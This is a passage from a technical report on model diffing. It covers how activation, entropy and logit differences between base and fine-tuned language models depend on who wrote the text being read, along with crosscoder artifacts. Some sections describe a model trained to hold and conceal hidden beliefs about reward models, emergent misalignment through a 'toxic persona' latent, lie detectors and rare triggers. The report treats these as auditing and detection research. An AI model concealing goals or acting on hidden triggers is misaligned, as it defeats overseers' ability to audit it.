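Inserting 38 SimpleRL tokens was enough to raise the base model's accuracy to that of the SimpleRL model, and inserting 29 base tokens removed the SimpleRL model's advantage. On the 2025 examination, 13 SimpleRL tokens per response raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to above 14%, slightly higher than the SimpleRL model's own. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps rose, and even the first few had a measurable effect when the main model wrote the rest of the response alone. Many of the swapped tokens would look interchangeable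 to a human reader.

The choice of which tokens to replace matters too. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), from the same team, tested several rules for replacing the base model's tokens. The most efficient rule replaced a token when the trained model gave it a much lower probability than the base model did. With this rule, replacing about 10% of tokens was enough to reach the trained model's accuracy. Replacing tokens at random raised accuracy much more slowly.

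These experiments are good evidence that the text accounts for a large part of the gap in accuracy. The base model wrote more than 90% of each response and still matched the trained model's accuracy once the text contained the right tokens. The experiments do not show that the trained model's computation is unimportant, because that model chose each inserted token after reading everything written so far, and its probabilities helped determine where the insertions went. The experiments also did not measure activations, so an internal feature could behave differently from accuracy.

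### Lower entropy on a model's own text

This report has so far assumed that a token has the same effect whoever wrote it. G. and Lindsey tested whether authorship itself changes how a model processes text.

One experiment measured the entropy of next-token predictions from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and its base version on five sets of replies to simple prompts such as "How do vaccines work?". The replies came from Llama itself and from Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi models. Each set appeared as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn, and with no chat template. The instruction-tuned Llama's average entropy was lowest on its own replies in every format, and lowest of all when those replies were in the assistant's turn. The base model's entropy was nearly the same on the Llama replies as on the others, and the format changed it only modestly.

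When five instruction-tuned models each read all five models' replies, every model had its lowest average entropy on its own replies. The base model's results are some evidence against the possibility that Llama's replies were simply easier to predict than the others, and this result is stronger evidence. If one model's replies were easy to predict, every reader would have low entropy on them, and if one reader were generally confident, it would have low entropy on every set. If every set were equally likely to give the lowest value and the readers were independent, all five would have their lowest entropy on their own replies about once in 3,000 times. The pattern also held when G. and Lindsey told all five models to write and read as a pirate, or as a scientist, so it is not limited to the default assistant's style.

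The difference grows with model size. G. and Lindsey compared two or three instruction-tuned models at each of four sizes. At about 2 billion parameters, a model's entropy was about the same on its own text as on other models' text, or slightly higher. At about 70 billion, it was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on the model's own text, which is a large gap for models whose entropy is already low on most tokens. The larger models were also trained differently from the smaller ones, so size may not be the only cause.

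G. and Lindsey used OLMo-3 32B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, to see which stage produces the difference. They gave each copy its own replies and those of the five models in the grid.

| Stage of OLMo-3 32B | Entropy on own text compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher in the other two formats |
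| After direct preference optimization | Lower in all three formats |
| After RLVR | Lower in all three formats, by a wider margin |

The first row fills a gap in the Llama experiment, where none of the five sets was the base model's own text. It suggests that a base model has no such advantage on text it wrote. The second and third rows are more surprising, because both stages normally train a model on text it did not write. (Direct preference optimization trains on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected.) Apparently, a model doesn't need to train on its own text to become more confident when reading it. These results come from one model, however, and other training recipes could give a different order.

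### What recognition means here

G. and Lindsey describe the lower entropy as implicit recognition of a model's own text. The term doesn't have to mean that the model represents having written the text. The results would also fit a simpler process, in which text that matches a model's predictions makes its next predictions more confident.

They tested this process directly. They took a fixed context, appended one of 20 possible next tokens, ranging from very likely to unlikely, and measured how the entropy of the following prediction changed. The *surprise* S of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If H is the entropy before the token and ΔH is the change in entropy after it, the results approximately followed a line:

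ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β.

Entropy is the expected surprise under a model's predictions, so S − H is how much more surprising the token was than expected. The slope a was similar for the base model on web text and for the instruction-tuned model on both web text and chat. The constant β was close to zero for both models on web text but strongly negative for the instruction-tuned model in a chat, so entropy fell there even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Pushing the model's activations towards those typical of surprising tokens also raised the entropy of its predictions, so the link between surprise and entropy is probably causal.

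Part of the process therefore exists before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning appears to amplify it in chats. The process explains how a model could respond to text it wrote without an internal label marking the text as its own. The average surprisal of a model's own tokens equals the average entropy of its predictions. Another model's tokens usually have higher surprisal, which keeps entropy higher.

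Style could still explain some of the difference, since a model may be more confident in a familiar style. A further experiment kept the opening words fixed. Llama wrote a few words in answer to a specific prompt, for example "Haggis is" when asked to describe haggis. G. and Lindsey then placed those words at the start of its reply to either the same prompt or a vaguer one, "Think of a food". In all eight pairs of prompts, the rest of the reply had higher entropy after the vague prompt, when the model might have been about to choose another food. The base model showed the opposite pattern. The opening and its author were the same in both conditions, so style alone cannot explain the result. However, the prompts and the text after the opening differed.

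Studies that ask models directly whether they wrote a text have had mixed results. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) lists two studies that found recognition above chance and one that found consistent failure in ten models. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models scored below the study's 90% baseline and rarely claimed a text as their own. They were close to chance when asked which of ten models had written a text. These findings are compatible with the entropy results, because a model could fail a direct question and still process its own text differently. When G. and Lindsey asked Llama whether someone else had written the start of its reply, its answer depended on stored information about the prompt and used different internal directions from those that track entropy and surprise.

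A model may also respond to the assistant's role rather than to authorship. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) found that 13 of 25 open models internally distinguish messages in the model's own role. Text in that role may not have been written by the model, so experiments on authorship should keep the role fixed.

### Hidden states when only the author changes

G. and Lindsey also looked at activations in Llama-3.1-70B, mainly at layer 21 of 80. They sorted tokens into bins by a quantity such as the entropy of the model's next prediction, then averaged the activations in each bin. From the lowest bin to the highest, these averages trace a curve through activation space. If two curves run in the same directions, the model represents the quantity similarly in both cases.

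The initial comparison was between the base model reading web text and the instruction-tuned model reading its own chat replies. The measure of similarity between the directions representing entropy was the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The average cosine was close to zero across all 80 layers. Because the comparison changed the model, the kind of text, the chat format and the authorship all at once, this result doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning moved the representation of entropy into entirely new directions.

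The control used the same instruction-tuned model and chat format throughout. The model read conversations in which the assistant's turns were written either by itself or by Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model. The two sets of curves were nearly as orthogonal as in the initial comparison, even though the weights had not changed. A separate comparison changed the model and kept the web text fixed.

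| Readings compared | Same model? | Same text? | Cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model on web text, instruction-tuned model on its own chat replies | No | No | −0.06 to −0.38 at layer 21 |
| Instruction-tuned model on its own replies and on Qwen's replies | Yes | No | Nearly as orthogonal as in the first row |
| Base and instruction-tuned models on the same web text | No | Yes | 0.33 to 0.74 for seven of eight quantities, 0.07 for the other |

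In the last row, where the text is the same, the method does find similar directions, so the low values are also less likely to be only noise. The exception is the entropy of the prediction before the current token. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents this quantity regardless of the text.

It is less clear whether the curves keep their shape when their directions change. G. and Lindsey measured this with a score that ignores rotation. They report scores of 0.2 to 0.5 in their main text, but at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities in their appendix.

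This control shows that two sets of activations can look almost unrelated even when the difference comes mainly from the text. Anyone who compares the base model B on ordinary documents with the fine-tuned model F on its own replies could therefore report a large internal reorganisation when the changes would be much smaller on shared text.

The control doesn't rule out that fine-tuning changed the representations. The base model had no entropy gap on the same replies, so sensitivity to authorship is probably a result of fine-tuning. A researcher could test whether the same is true of the hidden states by running the base model on both versions of the control conversations and comparing its curves. If those curves were also nearly orthogonal, the cause would be some general difference between Llama's text and Qwen's.

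Qwen's model has 3 billion parameters and Llama's has 70 billion, so the swapped turns probably differed in quality, accuracy and style as well as authorship. The hidden-state experiments used only Llama models, and the prompts were far simpler than the work of current AI agents, where a model's own text alternates with files and search results. The curves may also matter less than they appear to, because pushing activations along the entropy curve for the model's own text changed its actual entropy by only about 0.04 nats, although the curve covered a range of 0.93. The model evidently contains this information but doesn't use it much to set its confidence.

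### Why the two effects may not add up

If F responds differently to its own text, part of the gap between F and B appears only when F reads T<sub>F</sub>. This is an interaction, so the input effect and the mechanism effect, each measured from B reading its own text, do not add up to the gap.

For surprise, it is possible to prove that this must happen. The average surprise when model M reads text by model N is N's own entropy plus D(N‖M). (This assumes that N draws from its full set of probabilities, without discarding unlikely tokens.) D(N‖M) is zero if M and N give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. On T<sub>B</sub>, the mechanism effect is therefore D(B‖F), which is positive. On T<sub>F</sub>, it is −D(F‖B), which is negative. The interaction is the difference between them:

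interaction = −D(F‖B) − D(B‖F).

As a made-up example, suppose all replies are equally long, and B has an entropy of 1.5 nats per token on its own text and F has 0.3 on its own. Suppose also that D(F‖B) is 0.5 nats per token and D(B‖F) is 1.2.

| Average surprise per token | Reads T<sub>B</sub> | Reads T<sub>F</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Base model B | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Fine-tuned model F | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Surprise is 1.2 lower for F on its own text than for B on its own text. Starting from B on its own text, changing only the text lowers surprise by 0.7, and changing only the model raises it by 1.2. Adding these two effects predicts a rise of 0.5 instead of the observed fall, and the interaction of −1.7 accounts for the difference.

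A feature that closely tracks surprise will have a similar interaction. Such features probably exist, since G. and Lindsey found internal directions that track surprise and influence later predictions. The interaction does not require special sensitivity to authorship, because it would also arise between two base models trained on different data. The lower entropy on a model's own text is a separate finding, which the formula does not guarantee.

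The published grids cannot show how large the interaction is between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Llama's base model was run on the fine-tuned model's replies, but the fine-tuned model was not run on the base model's replies. Results for that missing cell would also need careful interpretation, because B's words rarely appear in F's own turn in normal use. G. and Lindsey make the same point about safety tests that supply the start of a model's reply, since the model may not continue as it naturally would.

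A third model C could help to separate these explanations, though no published study appears to have tried this with a full set of crossed measurements. C's replies to the same prompts are off-policy for both B and F. If the mechanism effect is similar on C's replies and on T<sub>F</sub>, sensitivity to authorship is probably not the main cause. If it appears only on T<sub>F</sub>, either F's style or its authorship could be responsible. The researcher could then have C rewrite F's replies while keeping their content, length and tone, and check whether the effect remains.

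### Detectors and off-policy training text

Safety researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something about the model, such as whether it is lying. Researchers can easily collect training examples by having the model read lies that people or other models wrote. But if the model's activations depend on who wrote the text, a probe trained this way may learn patterns that are absent or different when the model writes its own lies.

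Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested whether training on a model's own lies solves the problem. Their detectors were fine-tuned language models rather than probes, so the results are only indirect evidence about probes. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings designed to produce lies. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to detect lies, training on half of the types of lie and testing on the other half. Their score was the probability that the detector ranks a random lie above a random truthful answer, so guessing gives 0.5. Training raised the score from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but the score reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types.

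The detectors seem to have learned the surface form of each setting. For example, one trained on false denials of ability in one task worked fairly well on similar denials in chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Using a model's own text was therefore not enough to make a detector generalize. The experiment doesn't show how much it helped, because Hopkins and colleagues did not report a matching detector trained only on off-policy lies. The labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter changed when another language model reviewed them.

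## Comparing both models on the same text

When both models read identical text, the input effect is zero by design, so the researcher has nothing to reweight. What remains is a mechanism effect, averaged over whatever text T the researcher chose:

m(F, T) − m(B, T) = E<sub>(x, y)∼T</sub> [ d(x, y) ],

where d(x, y) is again the feature's strength in F minus its strength in B.

In the original hedging example, fine-tuning added one unit of strength on full caveats and changed nothing else. The mechanism effect on any text therefore equals the share of its tokens in full caveats.

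| Text that both models read (invented) | Share of tokens in full caveats | Mechanism effect |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| B's replies | 4% | 0.04 |
| F's replies | 20% | 0.20 |
| Leaflets about medicines | 40% | 0.40 |

Every row compares the same two models, but the size of the shift depends on the text. It is 80 times as large on leaflets as on newspaper articles, so a researcher who used only newspaper articles might conclude that fine-tuning had barely changed the feature.

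### Activation differences on unrelated web text

Narrow fine-tuning seems to produce a nearly fixed shift in activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with the models they started from. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to hide a secret word in a game, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences.

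The researchers ran both models in each pair on the first five tokens of 10,000 texts from a general pretraining corpus. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences separately at each of the five positions. These averages measure a mechanism effect on text that neither model wrote and that was unrelated to the fine-tuning.

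To interpret these average differences, they used Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a simple prompt and records which tokens the model then predicts. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the type of training. They also tried *steering* the fine-tuned models, which means adding a vector, in this case the average difference, to the activations during text generation. The models then produced text that resembled their training data even when the prompt was unrelated. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model produced the phrase "a cozy cat coffee".

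Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. A grader scored its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad topic.

| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and steered replies | 0 | 82% | 24% |
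| Activation differences and steered replies | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary web text improved in two of the three, so the shift had been making them worse.

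Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added up to 80,000 web texts. Adding only 4,000 made a large difference, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2. In the Llama model, the mixing also weakened the false beliefs the training was meant to instil. Those beliefs weakened much less in the Qwen and Gemma models, so a model can retain much of what it learned even when its activations on unrelated text contain little trace of it.

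Ordinary chat training also left little or no detectable trace, although it changes a model's behaviour a great deal. A small difference on unrelated text is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning changed little.

### Next-token scores and the choice of corpus

The same kind of comparison works on a model's outputs. A *logit* is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run both models on a reference corpus and subtract the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's at every position. They keep the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, usually the top 100, and count how often each token appears in these lists. About 1,000 texts of 30 tokens each are enough.

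This also measures a mechanism effect on text that neither model wrote, and a rotated residual stream would not distort it.

In a test on Qwen models trained on false claims about baking, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every ratio of fine-tuning data to unrelated text. Kocher and colleagues point out that Diff Mining can use changes among unlikely tokens, whereas the activation method needs a strong signal. Diff Mining may also have an advantage because it counts the largest rises, which an average activation can lose when rises and falls in different contexts cancel out.

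Their most demanding test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the models that score responses during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. Further training had taught the model to conceal these beliefs. With English web text as the corpus, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. With other corpora, it found tokens related to different beliefs. The table gives the share of positions at which each token was among those with the largest rises, and a dash means the token was not among the most frequent ones listed.

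| Token | English web text | Multilingual reasoning text | School mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 60.6% | 16.7% | 48.1% |
| "Kotlin" (a programming language) | 14.9% | – | 6.3% |
| "chocolate" | 12.5% | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| "color" | – | 16.8% | – |
| "odds" | – | – | 14.5% |

One hidden belief was that reward models favour colour words in Spanish replies, and another was about writing probabilities as odds. A reviewer using only English web text would probably have missed both. The weights were the same for all three corpora, so this is direct evidence that a mechanism effect depends on the text used to measure it.

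Diff Mining also found a result similar to the hedging example. In a Llama model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, the tokens whose logits often rose included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". This is a mechanism effect, but once the model writes its own replies, any such words it writes become part of its input and could raise a hedging feature through an input effect.

### The toxic persona feature

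*Emergent misalignment* is a surprising result of some narrow fine-tuning. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal cause in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the base model, then applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code.

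The researchers ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose on 44 evaluation prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. The tenth-ranked latent activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" latent.

If the averages included each model's own replies, a latent for villainous speech would have risen simply because the fine-tuned model wrote more of it. The study's Appendix D.2 describes each example as a system message, a user message and "optionally an assistant completion". For each model, the researchers averaged over all tokens outside the system message, then subtracted one average from the other. The appendix does not mention collecting separate replies from the two models, and the main text calls the data prompts. The most natural reading is that both models were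 run on the same 44 prompts without replies, which would make the rise a mechanism effect on the prompts.

A later replication shows that the finding does not depend on replies. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over the tokens of the same 44 prompts in four open models. They compared a version of each model fine-tuned on bad advice with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes caused by the field alone would largely cancel. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and "uncensored" personas rose in all four models.

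In Appendix D.7, Wang and colleagues also repeated their ranking, running both models on 100 random examples from each of the nine fine-tuning datasets instead of the evaluation prompts.

| Latent | Rank on evaluation prompts | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Not in the top 1,000 |
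| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |

Fifty-eighth out of 2.1 million is still very high, so someone with only the fine-tuning data could have found the toxic persona latent, but they would have had to inspect more than the first 50 latents. An auditor could well face this problem, because they often won't know in advance which prompts bring out an unexpected behaviour. The lower rank might mean that bad advice already activates the latent in the original model, which would leave less room for a rise, or that other latents rose more on this text. The ranks alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

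### What steering adds

A rise in a latent's average activation does not show that the latent affects what the model does, so Wang and colleagues took the 1,000 latents with the largest rises and added each one's direction to the original model's activations. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of responses incoherent. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious replies, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such replies.

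The size of a feature's rise is a poor guide to its importance. Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 features per model whose descriptions seemed relevant, and only 20% induced misalignment when steered. A feature's rank did not correlate with how well steering worked. Choosing features by their descriptions did help, since features drawn at random from the 200 largest rises almost never induced coherent misalignment.

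Steering also does not measure how much of the fine-tuned model's behaviour comes from a feature. In Gemma 3 27B, steering one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, but fine-tuning never produced more than 35%. Steering was evidently stronger than the change it was meant to imitate. A steered model's output also becomes part of its input, so the change in its behaviour combines the direct effect of the added vector with the effect of the text generated so far.

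### One model reading both bodies of text

The opposite design keeps the reader fixed and changes the text. If a model R reads both sets of replies, the difference is

m(R, T<sub>F</sub>) − m(R, T<sub>B</sub>).

When a single reference model R processes both texts, its weights stay the same, so the mechanism effect is zero by design and only an input effect remains. In the hedging example, that effect is 0.20 if R is the base model and 0.36 if R is the fine-tuned model. A third model with strength 1 on brief hedges and 3 on full caveats would give 4% × 1 + 16% × 3 = 0.52, which is more than the whole gap of 0.40. A third model is therefore useful for describing how two bodies of text differ, but not for calculating what share of an activation gap is due to the text.

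Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader, with a dictionary of about 65,000 latents. For each latent, they calculated the share of documents in which it was active and subtracted one dataset's share from the other's. They used this method to compare replies from LLaVA-Next with replies from Vicuna-7B, the language model it was fine-tuned from. The main difference was that LLaVA-Next inserted stray words such as "nobody" into its replies. A language model checked the replies and found such artefacts 8.6 percentage points more often in LLaVA-Next's.

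A difference found this way does not necessarily come from fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself, once with no system prompt and once with one stating that the model was being evaluated. The weights were the same, but structured thinking was 19 percentage points more common in its answers to programming problems with the prompt.

Counting the documents in which a latent is active can also make a difference in length look like a difference in content. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* measured an average reply length of 68 tokens for a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, compared with 496 before fine-tuning. If a latent had an independent 1% chance of being active at each token, it would appear in about half of the 68-token replies and 99% of the 496-token ones, even though its rate per token is the same.

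Both designs appear in research on *persona vectors*, which are directions in activation space that represent character traits. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) runs checkpoints saved during fine-tuning on the same 115 neutral prompts and measures how far the average activation at the last prompt token has moved along each trait direction. The model has not yet generated any text at that point, so any movement is a mechanism effect.

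The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a different measure, the *projection difference*, which developers can use to screen training data. It is the distance along a persona vector between the activations for a training sample and those of the base model. When developers screen data before training, the fine-tuned model does not exist yet, so the natural comparison is between the sample and the base model's own reply, both run through the base model. That would be an input effect with B as the reference and the training data in place of T<sub>F</sub>.

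*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It identifies the concepts that best distinguish the two, uses them to predict what training will teach, and checks the predictions by training a model. Differences in text can therefore help predict how a model will change, though they do not measure the change itself.

### Whether a shared text settles the question

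There is a good case for using only same-text comparisons, because they can reveal changes that never appear in the models' replies. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* examined a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is female. Two methods that compared only the replies to 1,000 real user prompts missed this assumption because the model never stated it in them. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent became substantially more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero.

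But a same-text comparison finds only changes that appear on the chosen text. Suppose fine-tuning raised a feature from 0 to 1 on one phrase, which makes up 1 in 10,000 tokens of web text and 1 in 50 tokens of F's replies. A sample of 1,000 web texts with 30 tokens each would contain about three tokens of the phrase, and the mechanism effect would be 0.0001. On T<sub>F</sub> it would be 0.02, 200 times as large. Web text would also miss any change that depends on the model reading its own output. Diff Mining succeeded on unrelated text because what the models had learned leaked into their predictions there, but the experiments with mixed training data show that this leakage can be weak.

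A comparison on one text also cannot show how much of the gap in normal use comes from changed text. Repeating the comparison on both T<sub>B</sub> and T<sub>F</sub> solves this by producing all four measurements. A third, unrelated corpus can show whether a mechanism effect extends beyond the models' own replies. These texts may not contain a rare trigger, such as a password that makes the model behave differently. To find that kind of change, the researcher needs prompts that include the trigger, unless its effect leaks into other prompts strongly enough to be detected there.

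## What a crosscoder can and cannot separate

A same-text comparison needs features to compare, but researchers often don't know which ones fine-tuning changed. A crosscoder supplies candidates. It learns a dictionary from both models' activations on the same tokens, and researchers usually use it to list features that seem to exist in only one model. Some features appear on that list because of the crosscoder's training objective, and others because of its training text.

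### The encoder, the decoders and the loss

Let h<sub>B</sub> and h<sub>F</sub> be the two models' activations at the same layer and token. The encoder turns them into a single strength for each feature i:

z<sub>i</sub> = ReLU( e<sub>i,B</sub>·h<sub>B</sub> + e<sub>i,F</sub>·h<sub>F</sub> + b<sub>i</sub> )

The vectors e and the number b<sub>i</sub> are learned, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. A feature *fires* on a token when its strength is above zero. Two decoders then reconstruct the two activations from the same strengths, each with its own directions d and its own constant vector c:

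ĥ<sub>B</sub> = c<sub>B</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i,B</sub>  and  ĥ<sub>F</sub> = c<sub>F</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i,F</sub>

Training minimises the average over tokens of

‖h<sub>B</sub> − ĥ<sub>B</sub>‖² + ‖h<sub>F</sub> − ĥ<sub>F</sub>‖² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub>( ‖d<sub>i,B</sub>‖ + ‖d<sub>i,F</sub>‖ ).

The last term is an *L1 penalty*. It grows with a feature's strength, which keeps most features at zero, and λ sets its weight. Lindsey and colleagues add the lengths of the two directions instead of joining them into one vector and taking its length. If F's direction has length 1, giving B's direction a length of 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1 but the combined length by only 0.005. Adding the lengths therefore pushes weak directions towards zero much harder. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that using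 the combined length produces no model-specific features.

To sort the features, researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two directions:

relative norm = ‖d<sub>i,F</sub>‖ / ( ‖d<sub>i,B</sub>‖ + ‖d<sub>i,F</sub>‖ )

A value near 0 marks a feature as base-only, near ½ as shared, and near 1 as fine-tuned-only. Researchers choose the cut-offs between these categories. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different formula. It classes a feature as fine-tuned-only if B's direction is at most a fifth as long as F's, and as shared if the shorter direction is at least 80% as long as the longer one.

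### Where the text comes in

Both models process the same tokens, so differences in the text they generate cannot by themselves make the paired activations differ. Suppose fine-tuning changed only the layers above the one being studied. F then generates different replies, but h<sub>B</sub> and h<sub>F</sub> are identical at the studied layer on every text. If the two models' parts of the crosscoder also start from the same weights, they receive the same updates throughout training and every feature stays shared. This is correct because any difference between the models' activations at that layer on their own replies comes entirely from the different inputs.

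The training text still affects the results in other ways. A crosscoder has a limited number of features, and the text determines which concepts are common enough to get one. Lindsey and colleagues do not state what text they used to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. Later studies, which give more detail about their text, compared other models. Minder and colleagues compared Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared models from different developers, such as Llama and Qwen. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) compared 10 narrowly fine-tuned models with the models they started from.

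| Study | Text that both models read | Who wrote the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | 100 million tokens each of web text and LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots | Other chat models |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | Equal parts web text and LMSYS-Chat | Other chat models |
| Kassem and colleagues | Web text, LMSYS-Chat, fine-tuning data, and new replies to 200,000 prompts | B and F wrote half of the new replies each |

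In the first two studies, neither model generated the chat replies in the training text, so those dictionaries may lack features for anything that happens only when F reads its own replies. Kassem and colleagues included both T<sub>B</sub> and T<sub>F</sub> and had both models read each reply, but these replies made up only about a tenth of their 200 million training tokens.

There is some direct evidence that the crosscoder's training text matters. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues removed chat transcripts from it, the number of model-specific features fell by about 20%, even though the two models had not changed.

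The choice of text also matters after the crosscoder is trained. If a researcher counts how often each feature fires on each model's own replies, the two counts come from different texts, so comparing them includes the effect of the different inputs, even for a feature with the same direction in both models.

The base model may never have trained on chat-formatted text. In the Gemma comparison, 40% of the fine-tuned-only features fired mainly on the chat template's marker tokens. Minder and colleagues also examined a crosscoder that another team had trained on the same two models without the template. Only 1.6% of that crosscoder's features were fine-tuned-only, compared with 4.3% in their own L1 crosscoder. They suggest that the missing template may be part of the reason, although the other team's crosscoder was also less than a quarter of the size.

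### False new features from the L1 penalty

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look new. They call the first *Complete Shrinkage*. Suppose a concept, when present, adds 2.0 to F's activation along some direction and 0.5 to B's. If the crosscoder reconstructs an amount r where the true amount is a, the loss is (a − r)² + λr, which is smallest at r = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1.2, the crosscoder reconstructs 1.4 in F and nothing in B. The feature then counts as fine-tuned-only, although the concept is a quarter as strong in B as in F.

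In *Latent Decoupling*, the crosscoder describes one shared concept with two features, one for each model. A single shared feature has a sparsity penalty of λz(‖d<sub>B</sub>‖ + ‖d<sub>F</sub>‖). A base-only and a fine-tuned-only feature that always fire together have the same total penalty, λz‖d<sub>B</sub>‖ + λz‖d<sub>F</sub>‖, and reconstruct both models' activations equally well. The loss therefore does not favor the correct description, even if the two models are identical.

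To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed *Latent Scaling*. For each fine-tuned-only feature, they remove its contribution from the reconstruction and compute what remains unexplained in each model's activations. They then use least squares to find the multiplier β that brings βz<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i,F</sub> closest to that remainder. The multiplier for B divided by the multiplier for F should be near 0 for a feature that is specific to F and near 1 for a shared one. In the example, the multipliers are 0.5/1.4 = 0.36 and 2.0/1.4 = 1.43, so the ratio is 0.25, which matches the concept's relative strength. A second ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstructions in place of the remainders. It is high if other features already reconstruct the concept in B, which indicates Latent Decoupling. Minder and colleagues accepted a feature as truly specific to F if the first ratio was below 0.2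 and the second below 0.5, so the feature in the example fails the first condition.

They also trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active features with *BatchTopK* instead of an L1 penalty. In a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values of z<sub>i</sub>(‖d<sub>i,B</sub>‖ + ‖d<sub>i,F</sub>‖) and sets the rest to zero. Without the L1 penalty, nothing pushes a weak direction to zero, and describing one concept with two features uses two of the n × k places. Both crosscoders had 73,728 features, of which about 100 fired on an average token.

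| Category by relative norm | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Fine-tuned-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 3,176 fine-tuned-only features in the L1 crosscoder failed the Latent Scaling test, while most of the 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. The same pattern held in two Llama models. The L1 crosscoder also had 109 pairs in which a base-only feature and a fine-tuned-only feature pointed in almost the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, so the change was in when the models use a concept, not in whether they have it.

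The count of 134 does not include everything new in the chat model. When Minder and colleagues compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 features with the 3,176 highest-ranked BatchTopK features, more of the BatchTopK features passed the test at every threshold they tried. Many features that pass this test as specific to F therefore miss the relative-norm cut-off.

Relative norm also predicted which BatchTopK features affect behaviour. The researchers added features to the base model's middle-layer activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how close the next-token probabilities came to the chat model's. Near the start of replies, the half of the 3,176 features ranked higher by relative norm closed 50% of the gap, and the lower-ranked half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower-ranked half closed more of the gap than the higher-ranked half.

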